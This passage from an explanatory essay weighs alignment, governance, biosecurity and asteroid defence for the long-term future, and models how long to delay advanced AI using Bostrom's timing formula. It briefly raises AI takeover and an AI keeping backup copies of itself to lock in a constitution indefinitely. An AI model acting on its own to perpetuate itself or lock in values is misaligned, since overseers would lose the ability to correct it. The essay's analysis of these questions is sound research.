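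Maxipok could still be good advice even if Dichotomy is false, provided that only a catastrophe would have lasting effects. Andreas Mogensen, at Tremlett's symposium, worried that changes to values and institutions would fade over time, whereas extinction is permanent. *Beyond Existential Risk* replies that AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely, by keeping backup copies of itself and checking them for changes. Star systems may also be much easier to defend than to attack, so whoever settles them first could keep them. MacAskill considers this kind of lock-in quite a bit more likely this century than extinction. Mogensen's gut reaction was that extinction is at least as likely.

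### Alignment, governance, asteroids and pandemics

The table shows how much different kinds of work gain for each percentage point of risk they remove, as a percentage of the value of the best feasible future. It assumes that asteroid risk is the same in every world, and that the risk of an engineered pandemic varies with how well a society is run, by the same proportions as in the four-world models, but not with the algorithmic ceiling. The governance programme cuts the same risks as alignment research and also makes every surviving future 1% better than it would have been.

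| Kind of work | Harsh governance link | Mild governance link |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid defence | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Biosecurity | 0.019 | 0.095 |
| Technical alignment | 0.028 | 0.138 |
| Governance that also improves surviving worlds | 0.122 | 0.210 |

Asteroid defence has the advantage of saving worlds of average value, but the chance of an extinction-level impact this century is perhaps one in a million, so there is very little risk to remove. In the harsh model, removing one percentage point of AI risk does thousands of times as much good as removing all the risk from asteroids, so asteroid defence can compete only if it costs very little.

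Biosecurity has a further disadvantage if another intelligent species would eventually replace humanity. If there were an even chance of this, and the new civilisation did as well as ours, both biosecurity figures would halve. Mogensen is more doubtful than MacAskill and Trammell that another intelligent species would evolve, because evolution may rarely produce a culture that accumulates technology. Mogensen therefore considers an engineered pandemic perhaps the most important extinction scenario. An AI that spread through space would leave no room for a successor, so work to prevent AI takeover wouldn't lose value in this way.

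People can also learn from a successful rescue what kind of protection they need. One reader of *Which World Gets Saved* pointed out that if a biosecurity programme stops a terrorist from killing everyone, the world contains people who are able and willing to try. They may use a different technology next time. Defences that work against any such attacker are therefore worth more than we would conclude from the first rescue alone.

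Governance work gains the most in the harsh model because so much of the value lies in worlds that would have survived anyway. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests temporary bans on claiming resources in space and international laws that expire unless governments renew them. MacAskill's *Better Futures* also lists preventing autocracy after human-level AI and improving how groups make decisions. These measures keep their value in worlds where alignment turns out to be easy.

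By the same arithmetic, heavy-handed governance is dangerous. A measure that removes one point of risk but makes surviving futures 1% worse loses about 0.07 in the harsh model and gains about 0.07 in the mild one. An alignment technique rarely makes surviving futures worse, which is a reason to prefer it when nobody knows which model is closer to the truth. The two kinds of work can also help each other. Another reader of *Which World Gets Saved* suggested that alignment research is more valuable alongside efforts to build coalitions of careful developers, since a technique does not help if the leading company ignores it.

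### The cost of forgoing or delaying AI

If a high ceiling makes the future far more valuable, never building advanced AI would also lose far more value, and could itself be an existential catastrophe. Suppose a future with AI would be worth 10% of the best feasible one and a future without it 1%. In expected value, accepting a 90% risk of catastrophe to build AI would then be no worse than giving it up for good.

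On Bostrom's 2003 figures, even a ten-million-year delay loses less value than one percentage point of existential risk. The best length of delay hardly depends on how good the future would be, because a better future raises the gain from making AI safer and the loss from waiting in the same proportion.

The answer changes for people who care only about those already alive. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares AI to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If AI kept everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live about 1,400 more years. Launching AI immediately would then raise life expectancy as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below 97%.

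That calculation compares launching now with never launching. When waiting is possible, the delay that gives existing people the most expected years of life is

(1/r) × ln[p × (m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

where p is the initial risk, r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are yearly death rates before and after AI. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months. If it falls by a fifth each year, the best delay is just over three years, and even an infinitely good life after AI would shorten that by less than two months. Once the life to come is good enough, people mainly want the best chance of reaching it, which can mean waiting.

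Bostrom leaves the long-run view for later work, but the formula is easy to adapt. m₀, which stood for the death rate, becomes the yearly chance that something other than AI destroys civilisation. If that chance is 0.05%, and such risks become negligible after a successful launch, the best delay rises from eight months to about 36 years. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls Bostrom's position accelerationist and finds it abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom summarises his position as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach the capability quickly and then perhaps pause before using it fully. Much of the difference between this and a long delay depends on whether future generations count.

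A delay could also become permanent. Bostrom suggests that people might decide to wait a little longer each time the launch date arrived. Suppose a pause would lower the risk from 20% to 15%. If a future without AI is worth almost nothing compared with one with it, the pause does more harm than good when its chance of becoming permanent exceeds about 6%. If a future without AI is worth half as much, the threshold is about 14%.

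The design of a pause therefore matters more in high-ceiling worlds, where people have more to lose by never resuming. A pause with an end date is less likely to become permanent. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Bostrom also sees less risk of a permanent pause when a leading company slows down by itself, because that pause ends when a competitor catches up, perhaps after only a few months. A strictly enforced global ban could last long enough for much more safety research, but nobody outside it could restart development if governments never lifted it.
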